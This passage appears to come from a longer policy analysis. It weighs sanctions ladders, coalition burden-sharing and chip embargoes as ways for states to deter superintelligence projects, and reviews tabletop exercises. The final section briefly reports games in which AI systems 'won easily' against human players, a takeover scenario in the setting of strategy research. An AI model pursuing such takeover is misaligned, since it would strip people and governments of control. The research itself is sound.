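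One remedy is to move the red line to something easier to observe. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) suggests acting against advanced chip factories or large concentrations of chips, well before anyone has automated AI research. It also warns of "salami slicing", in which a state advances in steps too small to justify a response. A numerical limit on the operations used in training helps with this, because a run either exceeds it or does not. But as algorithms improve, runs within the limit can produce more capable AI. If the operations needed for a given ability halved every year, a run at the limit of 10²⁴ operations three years from now would achieve what takes 8 × 10²⁴ today. The draft treaty therefore lets officials lower the limit quickly and restricts research into more efficient training, though a few researchers working on an algorithm are much harder to find than a factory.

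Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without exact red lines. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack might bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems to want to test where that line is. They also expect automated research to take months or years to produce ASI, which would leave time to react. But vagueness is less useful to a coalition than to a single nuclear power, because without an agreed trigger, any member can back out of its promise to act by arguing that a breach was not serious.

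### Acting together and sharing the retaliation

Under the proposed middle-power agreement, members would escalate in unison so that retaliation falls on all of them. But the target can retaliate against just one. Suppose a coalition has 20 members, each of which values membership at 2 units, and a superpower can do 10 units of damage in total. If the superpower spreads the damage evenly, each member loses 0.5 and stays. If it directs all the damage at one member, that member loses 10 and has good reason to leave, and the superpower can then threaten the next.

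A heavy penalty for leaving might hold the coalition together, but it would also make governments more reluctant to join. Compensating the victim seems better. In the example, the other 19 members could each pay it 0.5, which would leave it no worse off than they are. They would need to set up a fund beforehand, because members would be tempted to refuse once payment was due.

Smaller countries have further reasons to stay out. MIRI notes that monitoring other states is expensive for a small economy, and that companies will lobby against rules that don't bind their foreign competitors. It suggests that richer members pay more, that members get access to shared computing clusters, and that the coalition ban AI services from non-members. Access to computing power may be the most useful of these, since members would lose it by leaving.

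An expanded version of the simulation by Le and colleagues gives a little evidence about which coalitions would form. Language models played 13 parties to the dispute over American chip controls and formed 77 coalitions, none of which crossed the divide between the United States and China. The European Union, India, Taiwan and the main countries that make chipmaking tools joined the Western side. The result gives little reason to hope for a treaty led by both superpowers.

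### Hurting the target in time

A ladder can be too slow even if every member cooperates. Suppose its four steps come six months apart, so that isolation, the last step, begins 18 months after the first export controls. If the project needs two years from the first controls, isolation has six months to take effect. If it needs only one year, the broad embargo, the third step, begins on the day the project finishes. To act sooner, members would have to skip steps, which would give the target fewer chances to back down.

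MIRI's deadlines of hours and days would speed up the decision to impose sanctions but not their effect. MIRI expects an outsider's chips to wear out and become obsolete, but that happens too slowly to stop a project that is a year or two from success. The middle-power proposal acknowledges that timing is critical and predicts that diplomacy and economic pressure will be enough only if countries adopt the agreement early.

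Early steps may also help the target prepare. Suppose it needs 300,000 more chips and normally imports 50,000 a month. If the coalition begins with bank sanctions and bans chip sales three months later, the target can get all 300,000 by doubling its imports in the meantime. Russia's imports of sensitive electronics rose in a similar way before 2022.

The coalition can avoid this by restricting chips before wider trade. The middle-power agreement partly does this, because its members restrict hardware sales to every outsider from the start. They can no longer threaten to stop those sales as a punishment, but they can offer to resume them if the outsider joins. Renting chips to outsiders from supervised data centres would preserve both the threat and the offer, since nobody can stockpile rented computing power, though a government planning a secret project would probably not rely on rented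 chips.

### A target that expects total victory

The designers also concede that isolation may not stop a superpower that believes ASI is within reach. MIRI similarly thinks sabotage would only delay a state that hopes to dominate the world or fears that its rival will.

Suppose a government values dominance at 1,000 and thinks its AI project has a 10 per cent chance of achieving it. The project's expected value is 100, so the threat of losing 60 through isolation will not stop it. If a chip embargo cuts the chance of success to 5 per cent, the expected value falls to 50, and the same threat is enough to deter the government. A penalty too weak to deter on its own can therefore work once an embargo has made success less likely. If the government believes success is nearly certain, no realistic economic penalty will be large enough to deter it.

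One advantage of sanctions over sabotage is that they give a state more reason to comply. Researchers at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, point out that a state loses its AI programme whether it gives in or lets a rival destroy it, so the threat of sabotage gives it little reason to give in. Sanctions also threaten trade and finance, which the state can keep by complying.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a ladder is useful even against a state determined to continue. Each step shows how alarmed other states are, and the target must divert money from research to protecting its project. If the target rejects every demand, other states have clearer evidence of its intentions before they consider anything more drastic. This argument is fair, but the target can also use each step to estimate how long it has left. MIRI worries that a state which thinks it can finish before others stop it will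 "dash for the finish line", and that other states might then abandon the treaty and race too.

It is also doubtful that China now expects total victory. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes Séan Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence comes almost entirely from "US-associated actors", but warns that China may feel forced to race if that story takes hold. A coalition that announced penalties against a supposed Chinese race could help start one, so it has a reason to apply the same limits to everyone.

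### Making compliance end the pressure

Article XII gives the target more assurance about force than about sanctions. A member that uses force must publicly state its purpose, its targets and the conditions for stopping. It must stop once the coalition certifies that the dangerous work has ended, the target verifiably surrenders or destroys the equipment, or the member decides that the threat is over. The article sets no similar conditions for sanctions, although sanctions would normally come first. Applying the same rules to both could fix this.

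They could not as easily reassure a target about what happens after it joins. A state that wants to leave the treaty must give 12 months' notice and help neutralise its chip clusters and other means of building ASI. This makes sense for preventing a breakout, but a state that complies gives up its bargaining power for good and would have little left to threaten the other members with if they later made new demands.

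It may be easier to judge when to end the distillation penalties, because American laboratories can watch for suspicious accounts on their own systems. But if the suspicious traffic stopped, a laboratory might not know whether the Chinese company had complied or had learned to hide better. One network managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed copying with ordinary requests. The company would also gain little by complying, since the chip controls that apply to every Chinese company would remain. The Just Security proposal would probably need to offer something more, such as licences for a stated number of chips.

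### When the target is the United States

The United States is the most likely target if the aim is to stop whoever is ahead. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis that put the US share of the world's high-end AI computing power at about 74 per cent. American companies need new chips from allied countries, but those countries rely on the United States for their security.

| Country | What it could withhold | How soon American AI would suffer | What it relies on Washington for |
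|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | The most advanced chipmaking machines and their maintenance | Probably years for new machines, sooner for maintenance | Protection through NATO |
| Taiwan | Advanced processors and packaging | Within months | Arms, and possibly help against an invasion |
| South Korea | Much of the high-bandwidth memory | Within months | Troops that deter North Korea |

Taiwan could do the most damage with a chip embargo against the United States, but it also has the most to lose. The Netherlands has less to lose, but a Dutch ban on sales to the United States alone would achieve little as long as Taiwan went on selling it chips made with Dutch machines. In the 1970s the threat of losing American protection was enough to make South Korea and Taiwan give up nuclear projects, and it would probably be just as effective against a chip embargo.

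The US government could also cut its allies off from American AI, as it briefly did in June 2026 when it ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to two models. An embargo on new chips would have little effect on an American project that already had enough of them.

The middle-power agreement is meant to build a growing coalition that the United States and China would eventually want to join. If China joined, the coalition would have both Chinese minerals and the allies' chip industries, and the United States would be isolated. China would likewise be isolated if the United States joined first, so each would have a reason to join before the other. But it is hard to imagine Taiwan joining a coalition that includes China, and without Taiwan the coalition would lose its fastest means of pressure.

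Other writers propose different strategies for middle powers. Forethought recommends that countries such as Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan help the United States stay ahead of China and use the American need for their help as leverage. Anton Leicht, in an interview published by Reed, wants allied democracies to build their own frontier models at a cost of about $500 billion over four years. Neither plan would stop the race, and a coalition with its own frontier project could hardly punish others for having one. But Leicht's plan would make its members less vulnerable to losing access to American models.

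Middle powers would probably do better with modest demands. The United States might accept inspections of its largest training runs to keep its chip supply secure, since it could do so without giving up its lead. It is much less likely to abandon superintelligence under an embargo that its allies could not sustain for long. The middle powers' leverage will also shrink if American factories learn to make and package the best chips.

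### What happened when people played it out

TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session of *Intelligence Rising*, a tabletop exercise in which teams play governments and AI companies. Twelve former officials, academics and AI researchers played it in Paris, in a scenario set in 2026. Within an hour, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China. The moderator told the players that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, and the two powers were soon close to a showdown.

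The moderator judged that the risk of invasion had increased, so the session shows what one expert expected rather than how a Chinese government would behave. In reality, the United States restricted chip sales to China for four years without causing an invasion, although it never blocked them all. The players' decision to go straight to the most severe chip control is more informative. It suggests that governments under pressure might not follow a penalty ladder.

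MIRI reports on two other exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, in which the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other's projects. The sabotage slowed both sides, but MIRI had not yet seen a game in which even unrestricted attacks stopped AI development, though it calls its sample limited. This evidence concerns sabotage, but economic penalties would probably be no better at stopping a project that survives direct attack.

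One participant's account of two further games suggests that the outcome depends on who leads the coalition. The human players won easily when a competent and very worried American government led an international agreement to pause AI, but the AI systems won easily when China was the worried power and the other players behaved as expected. The participant thought China had much less leverage than the United States. Nobody appears to have run the most useful comparison, which would be to play the same crisis many times with a graduated ladder and many times with an immediate embargo, and count how often each ends in a deal, a war or a finished superintelligence.
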